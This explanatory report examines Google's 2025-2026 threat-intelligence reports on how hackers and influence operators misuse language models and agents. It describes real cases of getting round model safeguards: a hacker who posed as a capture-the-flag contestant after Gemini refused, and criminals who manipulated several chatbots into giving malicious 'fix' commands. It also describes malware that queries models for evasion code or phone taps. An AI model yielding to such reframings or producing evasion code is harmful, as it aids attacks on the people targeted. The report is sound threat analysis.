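# How Google's 2026 threat reports on malicious AI use moved from prompts to agents

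## Google's threat reports and how they are made

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the Google unit that tracks state-backed hackers, cyber criminals and influence campaigns. Since January 2025 it has published reports on how these people misuse artificial intelligence, especially language models. These are systems, such as Google's Gemini, that produce text or code in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. GTIG published four of the reports in 2026. In February it mostly described state-backed hackers who asked Gemini questions. By November it was describing agents, which are language models given a goal and a set of tools, that attacked websites without a human operating them.

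Many of the cases come from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which organisations call in after a break-in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says its investigations in 2025 took more than 500,000 hours. Google says it issues the AI reports regularly to improve shared understanding of misuse, and it also uses the findings to shut accounts and tighten Gemini's safeguards. But the company also sells protection against the threats it reports. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), the announcement of the November report, advertises a product called Google AI Threat Defense in the same sentence as it mentions the shift to autonomous attacks. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the individual cases, but it is a reason to trust the case descriptions more than the headlines.

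### The reports in order

The series began on 29 January 2025 with Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). GTIG's analysts reviewed prompts that known state-backed groups and influence operators had typed into the Gemini web application. A Google spokesperson said the research took place over the course of 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. The analysts found groups from more than 20 countries. Iranian hackers used Gemini most, and one group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of their use. Most requests were routine, such as debugging, translation, lists of publicly known software flaws and background on defence organisations. Some hackers tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, but they copied these from public web pages and Gemini rejected them. One group asked for code to flood a website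 with traffic and gave up when Gemini refused.

Google concluded that hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that this matched what she had seen. She added that hackers can get a lot of use out of code that is not malicious in itself, such as the code one Chinese group requested for reading Windows event logs. Her point applies to the later reports too, because refusals show how often people make obviously harmful requests, which a competent hacker seldom needs to make.

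The next report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) of 5 November, gave the series its present name. GTIG wrote that hackers' behaviour had changed "within the last year", and the report's dated cases are from June and August 2025.

Each 2026 report has an observation window, the months in which the activity it describes took place, which can be well before its publication date. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 12 February covers the final quarter of 2025, plus malware that GTIG had seen in September. For Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 11 May, GTIG defined the window only as "since our February 2026 report", which is roughly mid-February to early May.

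The period covered by the September report is less clear. In Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September, GTIG again counted from its previous report, which would mean May onwards. But SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) puts the activity in the second quarter, April to June, and mentions a theft of computing power in April, before the May report was out. Gizmodo quotes GTIG's phrase "over the past quarter", and the last complete quarter before September was also the second. April to June is therefore the best reading, though some of the material may date from July or August.

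Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, likewise covers the past quarter, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Its latest datable event is a rush of mostly useless attack code after a software fix on 21 October, reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The tracker therefore covers roughly August to October.

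The table gives subtitles for the reports that share the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* name.

| Published | Title or subtitle | Observation window | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* | 2024 | Google found hackers working faster with Gemini, without new capabilities |
| 5 November 2025 | *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools* | "Within the last year"; dated cases from June and August 2025 | Google reported the first malware it had seen calling a language model while running |
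| 12 February 2026 | *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use* | October to December 2025 | Google called language models essential tools for state hackers, but saw no breakthrough |
| 11 May 2026 | *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* | About mid-February to early May 2026 | Google found hackers with attack code, probably AI-built, for a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a zero-day) |
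| 8 September 2026 | *From Prompting to Autonomy* | Mainly April to June 2026 | AI agents helped one attacker take thousands of credentials in under six hours, SiliconANGLE reported |
| 16 November 2026 | *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* | About August to October 2026 | GTIG saw agents find and exploit flaws with no human in the loop, Otto reported |

Sources differ on which quarter the September report belongs to. Writing as a member of the GTIG team, Larsen (2026) calls the May report the "Q2 2026 AI Threat Tracker" in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, so the label follows the quarter of publication. By that rule, the September report is the Q3 tracker, which is how CyberInsider (2026) labels it. CTech (2026) calls it the Q2 tracker, presumably because of the period it covers.

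### Where the evidence comes from

In May Google named three sources: Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and GTIG's own research.

Google has the prompts that users send to Gemini. In January 2025, Google said that GTIG tracks state-backed groups through their servers and other technical traces, and matches those traces to activity on Google's platforms. Analysts then read the groups' prompts with help from a language model, according to Google. Knowing who sent a prompt matters because prompts often look innocent. The November 2025 report describes a China-linked hacker who, after Gemini refused to help, posed as a contestant in a "capture-the-flag" hacking competition and got useful answers. Google noted that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. A hacker whom GTIG has not yet connected to any group can therefore easily pass for a student.

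Google can learn a lot about an attack from prompts. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of its control server and its encryption key, and Google used both to disrupt the campaign. But GTIG cannot tell whether a hacker used Gemini's answer without separate evidence of what the hacker did next. In February, for example, it described a group that looked up email addresses with Gemini and soon afterwards sent deceptive messages to all of them.

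Google does not see prompts that people send to other companies' models, or to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run privately. For example, GTIG saw only limited use of Gemini by Russian state hackers in 2024, but in June 2025 it identified the Russian group APT28 using malware that sent prompts to a different model, Qwen, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The evidence came from the malware, because Google's own records could not have included those prompts. The two findings cover different periods, so they do not prove that Russian groups had been using other models all along, but they do show that a low count on Gemini is weak evidence of low AI use. SiliconANGLE reports that by 2026 GTIG suspected a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, away from the monitoring on commercial services.

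Other developers fill part of the gap by reporting on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers misuse of its model Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Mandiant's investigators start inside a victim's network, with the logs and whatever files the attacker left behind. They can often reconstruct what happened, in what order and how fast, regardless of whose model the attacker used. They traced the credential theft in the September report this way. But Mandiant cannot investigate a break-in that nobody noticed, or one where the victim hired a competitor. And if an attacker used a model beforehand, to write an email or a tool, the victim's logs may not show it.

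GTIG's own research gathers what hackers expose to outsiders: malware samples, advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums, and servers that their owners left open. An open server can hold a whole operation, including tools and stolen data, and the main case in November is based on one. This evidence covers only careless operators, because those who lock their servers stay out of view. A malware sample shows what the code can do, but not whether anybody attacked with it. Google marked two of the five malware families it listed in November 2025 as experimental.

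Outsiders can check malware for themselves, but they can't check Google's reading of Gemini prompts in the same way. The security company ESET identified PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in the May report, before GTIG wrote about it. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, wrote its own report on the APT28 malware.

The mix of sources has also changed. The January 2025 findings covered the Gemini web application. By November 2025 GTIG was drawing on what it called the broader threat landscape, and Google's descriptions of the September and November 2026 reports mention "Gemini and other non-Google tools". GTIG was widening its coverage in the same months that hackers were changing their habits, which makes trends across the reports harder to interpret.

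### The stages of an attack and three uses of AI

Google sorted the January 2025 requests by seven stages of an attack, from "reconnaissance" to "actions on objectives", but four stages are enough to follow the cases. For example, a hacker might want the drawings of a small company that makes aircraft parts. The hacker first researches the target and finds an accounts clerk's name on the company's website. To gain entry, the hacker emails the clerk a link to a fake login page, where the clerk types a password. The hacker uses that password to get inside the network, finds an administrator's password in an old file and moves to the server that holds the drawings. In the last stage, theft, the hacker copies the drawings to a machine outside the company.

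AI can come into this at any stage. What separates the cases in the reports is who decides the next step.

In the simplest use, a hacker asks Gemini to summarise a clerk's job or polish an email, reads the answer, and does the rest by hand. Nearly all the uses in the January 2025 report are of this kind.

A program can also call a model. The hacker plants malware containing a prewritten prompt on the clerk's computer. The malware sends the prompt to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The model returns a command, such as one for collecting documents, and the malware runs it without anyone reading it first. The programmer set the order of these steps in advance, and the model supplies only the command. APT28's malware worked this way.

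An agent gets a goal and tools instead of a script. If told to fetch the drawings, it might try the clerk's password on the server, read the error message, search for a better password and try again, without anyone having planned those steps. In February Google defined agentic AI as systems that can reason through complex tasks, make independent decisions and carry out several actions "without constant human oversight". That definition still allows for a good deal of human involvement. An agent may handle one stage or all four, and a person may still have picked the target or gained the initial access. For instance, the attacker in September's credential theft had broken into a cloud system before putting the agents to work there.

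Some software falls between these uses. PROMPTSPY sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and follows the model's instructions on where to tap or swipe, so it is both a program calling a model and close to an agent. In January 2025, Google had made a rougher distinction between hackers who use a model to speed up their own work and hackers who instruct a model or agent to take a malicious action. The overwhelming majority of the activity it saw at that time was of the first kind.

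### Confidence wording and group names

GTIG follows the conventions of intelligence analysis, so its choice of words indicates what kind of support a claim has. "Observed" normally means that GTIG has direct evidence, such as a prompt, a file or a log. "Assess", "believe" and "likely" mark conclusions that analysts drew from such evidence. "High confidence" means that they think the evidence is good, but not that the conclusion is certain.

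Google's claims about a single case can differ in strength. For the zero-day in May, Google had "high confidence" that the attackers used an AI model, based on the style and content of the code, and did "not believe" the model was Gemini. Its claim that its own discovery "may have prevented" the attack is much weaker. Negative statements also need careful reading. GTIG's September statement that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets covers only what GTIG could see.

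In Google's group names, APT plus a number marks an established group. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, Google's term for government-backed hacking. UNC plus a number marks a cluster of activity that GTIG has not yet fully classified. Google may still link a UNC cluster to a country. In February it described UNC2970 as backed by the North Korean government, but UNC6418 as unattributed. Google can also be unsure whether activity belongs to a known group, as with activity "likely associated" with the Chinese group APT41. With phrases such as "China-nexus", Google claims a connection to a country without saying how far its government directs the work.

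Many groups have more than one name. APT28 is also called FROZENLAKE, TEMP.Zagros is also called Muddy Water, and UNC6780, a criminal group, is better known as TeamPCP. Malware can have several names too, such as the program that GTIG calls PROMPTSTEAL and CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG. Otto reports that in the main case of November 2026, GTIG found comments in Russian in the code but declined to name a group or a state. "Russian-speaking" in coverage of that case therefore refers only to language and does not imply a link to the Russian government.

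## February: state hackers ask Gemini for help

Most of the hackers in the 12 February report used Gemini for routine tasks, such as looking people up, translating messages and debugging code. Google called this a consistent finding of the past year, but GTIG now knew more about what the hackers did afterwards. In the last quarter of 2025, it saw "direct and indirect links" between prompts and real attacks, though the strength of those links varies a lot between cases.

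### Matching prompts to a phishing campaign

The best link between the use of Gemini and a later attack involves UNC6418, the group that GTIG has not connected to any country. Google says the group used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive login details. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw it target all of those accounts with phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

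Google did not publish how GTIG made the match, but its usual method suggests the steps. Analysts would first use technical traces to tie the person typing the prompts to UNC6418. They would then compare the addresses in the prompts with a list of the phishing campaign's recipients, which has to come from outside Gemini, such as from an email system or a victim. If the same addresses appear on both lists, and the request times show that the prompts came first, the analysts have a link.

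An invented example shows why a complete overlap is persuasive. Suppose a ministry publishes 200 staff addresses, a hacker asks Gemini about five of them, and a phishing campaign later reaches 20. If the campaign were unrelated to the prompts and chose its recipients at random, the chance that all five would be among the 20 is about one in 160,000. The true chance of a coincidence would be higher because hackers don't choose at random, and two unconnected groups with an interest in Ukrainian defence might well target the same senior officials. GTIG also identified the same group behind both the prompts and the phishing, which makes its case stronger than the overlap alone would.

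The match does not show how much Gemini contributed. GTIG found that UNC6418 attacked every account it had looked up, but the group may have attacked others too, so Gemini may have supplied the whole target list or a small part of it. Someone with a search engine could probably have done the same research more slowly. UNC6418 chose whom to target and ran the campaign, and Google did not say that Gemini wrote any of the messages or gave out any passwords. Google also did not say how many addresses were involved or whether anyone fell for the phishing.

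The link is weaker for Temp.HEX, a Chinese group better known as Mustang Panda. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, its hackers used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on individuals, including people in Pakistan, and on the structure of separatist organisations in several countries. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of this research, but soon afterwards the group added "similar targets in Pakistan" to its campaign. Since these targets were similar rather than the same, the group may have acted on Gemini's output, or it may already have been interested in such people.

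### Researching a false identity

The Iranian group APT42 often approaches its victims under a false identity. It has imitated media brands and sent phishing emails to Israeli journalists, cybersecurity professionals and computer science professors, according to The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*. In late 2025 its hackers gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or situation that would get the person to respond. For a professor who studies water policy, the persona might be the organiser of a water conference. They also used Gemini to find official email addresses and research the target's possible business partners, so they would have a believable reason to get in touch.

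APT42 also used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages and to explain phrases and references that a foreigner would miss. People have long recognised phishing by its clumsy grammar, and Google warned that language models can largely remove this clue. It also described "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over several messages before the target receives a malicious link or file.

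The APT42 case does not go quite that far. The hackers picked the target and found the biography, and Gemini suggested whom to impersonate. Google named no victim or phishing campaign that resulted from these prompts. A few days later, John Hultquist (2026), GTIG's chief analyst, made the broader claim in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that North Korean and Iranian groups had gone from adding AI to their existing deceptions to using it to develop the deceptions and "support complex interactions". The biography prompts are good evidence that hackers used AI to develop a deception, but Google published no comparable example of the complex interactions.

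UNC2970, the North Korean group, poses as corporate recruiters and focuses on the defence sector. Its hackers asked Gemini about major cybersecurity and defence companies, specific technical jobs and their salaries, presumably to make fake job offers believable. That purpose also fits a separate GTIG study of the defence industry from the same month. According to The Hacker News (2026), the study's main themes include direct approaches to employees and the exploitation of hiring by North Korean and Iranian hackers.

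Google did not connect UNC2970's questions to any particular fake job offer, and real recruiters ask the same things. Google acknowledged that the activity blurs the line between professional research and preparation for an attack.

In May Google described hackers doing the same kind of research in the spring, with prompts asking for the hierarchy of finance, internal security and human resources departments at large companies. One hacker asked for the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer and for photographs of the person using it. Knowing the model would help someone choose or build an attack for that machine, but Google again reported only the preparation.

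### Help with code

APT42 also used Gemini as a programming assistant. While developing new malware and other attack tools, its hackers asked Gemini to find errors, write code and research ways of exploiting software flaws. Hackers whom GTIG considered likely associated with the Chinese group APT41 repeatedly gave Gemini the README pages of open-source tools, the instructions that come with a program, and asked it to explain what the tools did and give examples of how to use them. They also used Gemini to translate code and to fix problems as they came up.

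In both cases the hackers decided what to build, and Gemini explained, repaired or wrote parts of it. Google said this sped up their work, but it did not measure the time saved or link the code to a particular break-in. The README questions suggest fairly modest help, since the tools and their instructions were public and Gemini gave the hackers a quicker way to learn them.

Criminals left clearer evidence of AI in actual attacks. In November 2025 GTIG found COINBAIT, a ready-made set of phishing pages that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange. Google concluded that its makers had probably built it with Lovable AI, a service that creates web applications from written descriptions. The pages loaded images from Lovable's servers, and the code was full of the wordy progress messages that language models tend to write. Unlike in the UNC6418 case, where they started from prompts, the analysts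 inferred the use of AI from the attack tool itself.

In another campaign, which GTIG first saw in early December, criminals used chatbots to spread malware. They manipulated ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok into writing instructions for fixing a common computer problem, such as a full disk, with a malicious command as the solution. Then they used the chatbot's sharing feature to create a public link and bought advertisements to bring people to it. Victims saw a page on a trusted company's site and pasted the command into their own computers, installing malware. One program distributed this way, ATOMIC, steals browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from Macs. According to Google, getting people to paste a command was a well-established trick, and only the use of shared chats was new.

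### No breakthrough, and no agents in use

Google concluded in February that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operators "achieving breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It also found that criminals had made no breakthrough in developing their own AI tools. Yet it wrote that language models had become "essential tools" for government-backed groups. Both can be true, because people can depend on a tool every day without being able to do anything new with it. But Google never defined a breakthrough, so its conclusion is hard to test. Defenders who have to keep up with attackers might consider a large enough gain in speed a breakthrough.

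Google's tone was also calmer than three months earlier. In November 2025 it had written that adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and had announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". In February it emphasized productivity gains again. The November claim rested on malware that calls a language model while it runs, whereas the February assessment was mostly about established groups and their prompts. Hackers had not given up their earlier uses of AI, but the new example of such malware in February, HONESTCUE, looked to GTIG like the work of one person or a small group still testing an idea.

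Google wrote that it had "detected a tool, AutoGPT, advertising the alleged generation and maintenance of autonomous agents", but that it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild", meaning in real operations. The word "alleged" suggests that Google was not convinced the tool worked as advertised, but it expected more products of this kind to appear on criminal markets.

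Some hackers were experimenting with agent software, however. In the same report, Google described the Chinese group APT31 trying out an agent toolkit in connection with specific American targets, and another Chinese group, UNC795, trying to build an AI tool for checking code. Hultquist went further on 18 February, writing that agentic capabilities "are being used" by groups such as APT31 to automate reconnaissance, although he called this experimentation. His sentence is hard to reconcile with Google's statement unless "autonomous" is read strictly, to mean that no person directs the agent. In that sense, a group could have an agent tool do some of its research without running autonomous agents.

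Google's finding on agents did not last the year. By November Google was writing of threat actors who increasingly deployed "autonomous multi-agent frameworks".

### Influence operations in February and May

Influence operations spread political messages while hiding who is behind them. In February Google reported that operators had asked Gemini to help write articles, produce other material and fix code. Actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were making political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. The operators chose the message themselves and used Gemini to help produce the content. Google had not found the generated content in circulation and saw no sign that anyone had successfully automated a campaign.

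GTIG's failure to find the material doesn't show that the operators never used it. When GTIG investigates phishing, it can compare the addresses in a prompt with the people who received the messages. A propaganda article has no list of recipients to check, and an operator can rewrite it, translate it or print it on a poster before anyone else sees it.

In May Google repeated this conclusion almost word for word, saying that none of the attempts had "created breakthrough capabilities for IO [information operations] campaigns". But it noted that operators seemed to be getting better at building software for their own work, and that more of them were using AI-generated narration on divisive political subjects.

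The main example was Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that impersonates news organisations. Its makers took a journalist's genuine video report and added a montage with false claims, narrated in a voice that sounded so much like the journalist's that GTIG suspected AI cloning. GTIG found the video by tracking the open internet, and Google did not say which AI tool the makers had used. GTIG's statement that it had not found generated content in circulation concerned material that operators had asked an AI tool to help make, so this case doesn't conflict with it.

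The cloned voices in Google's May 2026 example had been in use for at least a year, so they don't mark a change between February and May. The campaign dates back to at least January 2024, when the news agency AFP and a research collective described it under the name Matryoshka, according to Recorded Future (2024). For *Stolen voices* (2025), ISD, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 135 of the campaign's posts on X from January to March 2025. In roughly 40% of the videos, the makers had added AI-generated speech to what appeared to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers. They impersonated academics about four times as often as people in other fields, probably because academics sound authoritative but few viewers know their real voices.

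Even with the voices, all but one of the posts in ISD's sample attracted little attention from real people. The exception was a video that falsely claimed the American aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. It got more than 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it. ISD found that most of the other posts' likes and shares came from a network of automated accounts, all within a single minute shortly after posting. These findings support Google's verdict, at least on audience size.

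The campaign can still do harm without a large audience. Its posts tag journalists and researchers to get them to check false stories, and the people it impersonates have to deal with words they never said. In *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst, a Finnish company that has followed the campaign closely, counted nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024, using the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Cheap AI speech helps with this kind of work because quantity matters more than whether any one video succeeds. The campaign was still running in September 2026, when Meyer (2026) reported in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* that it had turned to state elections in Germany.

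Google kept to its verdict in September. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company saw productivity gains in translation, content and creating false personas, but no major advance. Google had not observed anyone successfully using interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign.

A month later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had disrupted a Russian and an Iranian operation that used invented journalists and a think tank as fronts. The company rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale of severity. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, noted that they were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

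Google assessed whether AI had given operators a new capability, while OpenAI rated how serious the campaigns were. A fake think tank can do damage with ordinary, competent prose, so OpenAI's ratings don't refute Google's verdict, but they show that "no breakthrough" doesn't mean "no serious effect". Neither company's assessment shows whether such campaigns change what people believe, which *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats as an open question. DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft their campaign doctrine.

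### What Google did about the accounts

Google said it had disabled the "assets" (accounts and projects on its services) associated with the activity of UNC6418 and every state-backed group in the February report. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also used the findings to improve Gemini and its classifiers, programs that screen for signs of misuse. Google had described its response in nearly the same words in November 2025. In February it did not say how many accounts it had closed or what the groups did next.

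Better classifiers and a better-trained model work best against obviously harmful requests, such as a request for malware. They help much less against UNC2970's questions about salaries, because a model that refused those would also refuse job seekers. The National CIO Review's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* similarly says that the intent behind the activity is hard to recognise because it looks like ordinary business use of AI. To stop this sort of research, Google has to identify the person and close the account.

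By the time Google closes an account, the person using it may already have the answer. UNC6418 sent its phishing messages, and Google did not say whether it closed the accounts before or after that. Press coverage in February mostly repeated Google's description of its response. The Record came closest to criticism by reporting the action against Temp.HEX alongside Google's admission that the group had later included similar targets in Pakistan. This shows that losing access to Gemini did not necessarily stop an operation, though it doesn't prove that the ban failed, since the hackers may have finished their research first.

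The best evidence that account bans have limits came from Google. In May it described UNC5673, a Chinese cluster that overlaps with Temp.HEX, using software that combines several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A group with such a pool can lose one account and keep using the others. Another Chinese cluster, UNC6201, tried to use a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Closing accounts still slows these groups, costs them money and may expose connections between them, but it is unlikely to keep a determined group away from AI for long.

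A ban at Google also doesn't apply at other companies. Anthropic has disrupted operations on Claude by users including suspected state-sponsored groups. It says it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which lets those companies look for the same people on their own services.

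## Malware that calls a language model while it runs

Most malware contains all its instructions, so a security company that has studied one copy can recognise others. Antivirus software does this partly with signatures, which are stretches of code known to belong to a particular program. In 2025 GTIG began to find malware that was written without some of its instructions and got them from a language model after reaching a computer. This left less code for antivirus software to recognise.

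Such malware has a drawback for the attacker because it depends on somebody else's service. To call a model like Gemini, a program has to send an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account behind the request. The company that runs the model can cancel that key.

### The first examples, from 2025

GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, and opens a harmless-looking installer as cover. According to Google, a component called "Thinking Robot" regularly prompts Gemini for new code that will get past antivirus software. It requests only code, so that the program can use the answer directly. Another variant uses Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. Each new version must include the API key and the rewriting instructions so that it can produce the next one.

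In the "Thinking Robot" version of PROMPTFLUX, the author had disabled the function for updating the program, though it still saved Gemini's answers in a log file. Other features were unfinished, and the program limited the number of calls it made to Gemini. Google concluded that the author was still developing or testing the malware, and that the malware could not yet break into a victim's network or device. The file names suggested that the author was a criminal who wanted money and hoped to trick a wide range of people.

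PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine, was the first malware GTIG saw calling a language model in a real operation. It is disguised as an image generator. While the user answers its questions about the picture, it sends prewritten prompts to the Qwen model in the background. It uses one prompt to get commands that collect information about the computer and its network, and another to get commands that copy documents from the user's folders. It then runs these commands and sends the results to the hackers' server.

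A competent programmer could write these commands in a few minutes, but getting them from a model let APT28 leave them out of the program. Leaving them out may not have been enough to hide the program, because Google found newer samples in which the developers had also disguised the code in conventional ways.

### HONESTCUE and the harmless request

GTIG first saw the HONESTCUE malware in September 2025 and described it in the February report. HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed prompt and gets back C# source code, which it compiles in memory. The new code then downloads and starts a second piece of malware, which in some cases the author had stored on servers belonging to the chat service Discord.

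Google says this method leaves no trace of the malicious code on the disk, where antivirus software would normally look for it. But in one of the three prompts Google published, the malware's author asks for code that saves the second program as a temporary file before running it. In another, the author forbids writing any files, so they apparently tried both ways. In the third, the author asks only for a program that displays a greeting, which programmers often write first to test a new set-up.

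None of these requests looks suspicious by itself. Installers and update programs routinely download and run files, and their programmers might well ask Gemini for the same code. HONESTCUE is malicious because of what it downloads and because the victim hasn't agreed to it, neither of which appears in the prompt. PROMPTFLUX's prompt is easier for Gemini to refuse because it is an explicit request for help evading antivirus software.

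Google judged that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE, mainly because of the samples GTIG had found. There were many, with small changes from one to the next, as if someone were improving the program step by step. They all came from a single user of VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs at once, and GTIG suspected that this user was testing which versions would be caught. The developer also used Discord to test delivery of the second program, which GTIG took as a sign of limited sophistication.

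This is good evidence that somebody was developing HONESTCUE, but it includes no victim. GTIG could not connect the malware to any group it knew. The evidence is biased towards experiments, because malware developers who test their versions on VirusTotal leave a record there.

In May Google described HONESTCUE differently, as malware that prompts Gemini for ways to disguise VBScript code so that it can modify itself. This is almost certainly a mistake, so the February description is the one to rely on. The May sentence nearly repeats Google's November 2025 description of PROMPTFLUX, and in February Google had distinguished the two programs by explaining that HONESTCUE does not use the model to update itself. The May description also does not seem to concern a new version, since it refers to "prior reports". A table in the May report lists HONESTCUE under "Evasion Payload Generation" and PROMPTFLUX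 under "Dynamic Modification", which fits the earlier accounts.

### PROMPTSPY and the phone screen

ESET discovered the Android malware PROMPTSPY in February 2026. It uses Gemini to work out where to tap to lock itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Users can close an app by swiping it away in that list, and the system may close it too, but locking the app keeps it open. Many phones offer this lock, but the steps differ between manufacturers, so a program that always taps the same spot would fail on many of them.

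The victim first has to install an app that imitates a bank's app and allow it to use Android's accessibility service. The service is meant to help people with disabilities and lets an app read the screen and press buttons. PROMPTSPY then shows a loading message while it opens the recent apps list behind it.

Next, PROMPTSPY converts the screen into text that gives the label, type and position of every element, and sends this to Gemini with the goal of locking the app. Gemini returns an action and its coordinates. In the exchange ESET published, the first action was a long press on the app to open a menu that should contain the lock option. PROMPTSPY performs the action, then sends Gemini a description of the new screen. It keeps the earlier prompts and answers so that Gemini can follow a task with several steps. The prompt includes an instruction not to assume the task is finished, and the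 loop continues until Gemini's response confirms that the app is locked.

All this only keeps the app open. ESET called the AI a "relatively minor part" of the code and said the malware's main purpose was remote control, which works without Gemini. The attackers can watch the victim's screen, tap and type on the phone, and record the PIN that unlocks it. ESET also found an earlier version, VNCSpy, that had the remote control but no AI.

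In May, Google reported that a separate piece of code added the goal to PROMPTSPY's fixed instructions for Gemini. GTIG concluded that the malware's author had probably designed it to carry out other tasks on the phone as well. ESET had written that the prompt was fixed in the program and could not be changed. These descriptions can both be correct, because the author could easily put a different goal into the next version even if nobody could send a new one to a phone that was already infected. But the only goal ESET published was locking the app, and Google named no other, so the wider use is an inference from the design.

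GTIG also found that PROMPTSPY can replay a recorded PIN or unlock pattern to get back into a phone, and that the attackers can restart the malware through Google's Firebase messaging service when the phone is idle. Google said its analysis revealed "previously unreported capabilities", but ESET had already reported some of what it described, including the invisible layer that PROMPTSPY places over the uninstall button so that tapping it has no effect.

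There is little evidence of real victims. ESET had not detected PROMPTSPY on any device running its products and thought it might be a proof of concept. But somebody uploaded four samples to VirusTotal from Argentina on 10 February, and ESET traced them to a website that had distributed the malware. A related Spanish-language site imitated Chase Bank. Both sites were offline by the time ESET investigated. Somebody had evidently prepared a campaign against people in Argentina and may have carried it out, but the uploads could have come from a victim, a researcher or the attackers.

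In May, Google described no victims either. It said its current checks had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play. This is reassuring for people who only install apps from there, but it isn't evidence about the campaign, because according to ESET the malware came from its own website and had never been on Google Play.

### Decoy code written in advance

The May report also covers CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian-linked hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Google calls them "AI-enabled malware", the same term it uses for PROMPTSPY, but the hackers used a model while writing these two, and the finished programs do not call one.

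The model generated decoy code for LONGSTREAM, a program that downloads other malware. The decoy code does nothing for the attack but makes the program look more ordinary. Around the download function, GTIG found blocks of code for unrelated administrative tasks, including 32 separate queries about whether the computer was on daylight saving time, which a legitimate program might need to check once. The repeated queries fill the code with activity that seems harmless to antivirus software or to an analyst reading quickly.

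CANFAIL contained clearer evidence of AI use. Its code had comments, apparently written by the model, that identified blocks the program did not use. Google inferred from these that the hackers had asked for large amounts of inactive code, probably to disguise the malware. The hackers could have deleted the comments in a minute, and a more careful group would have, so this kind of use is probably more common than the known cases suggest.

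These two programs are better documented in real use than most malware that calls a model during an attack. GTIG found them, like PROMPTSTEAL before them, in operations against Ukrainian organisations. Neither Google nor ESET has described a confirmed victim of PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE or PROMPTSPY.

### How much the model decides

In May Google wrote that models allow malware to "act autonomously" and to carry out commands "devoid of human supervision". The second description is true of most malware. For example, an ordinary program that copies every document on a computer also runs without supervision. A better test is which decisions the malware's author left to the model, and what the malware could still do without it.

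| Malware | What the model supplies during the attack | What the author decided | Effect of losing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the program, at least by design | When to rewrite the program, and why | It stops changing |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands for Windows | What to collect and where to send it | It has no commands to run |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts a second program | What that code must do | It cannot fetch the second program |
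| PROMPTSPY | Each tap or swipe | The goal and the kinds of action allowed | It cannot lock itself in the recent apps list, but remote control still works |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Nothing | Everything | None |

PROMPTSPY comes closest to autonomy, because Gemini reacts to a screen that the malware's author has never seen and can try something else if a tap fails. That autonomy ends when the app is locked. In PROMPTSTEAL and HONESTCUE, the model writes the code that a prompt requests and receives no feedback on the result. None of these programs lets the model choose a victim or decide what is worth stealing. The agents in the credential theft described in the September report had far more to decide.

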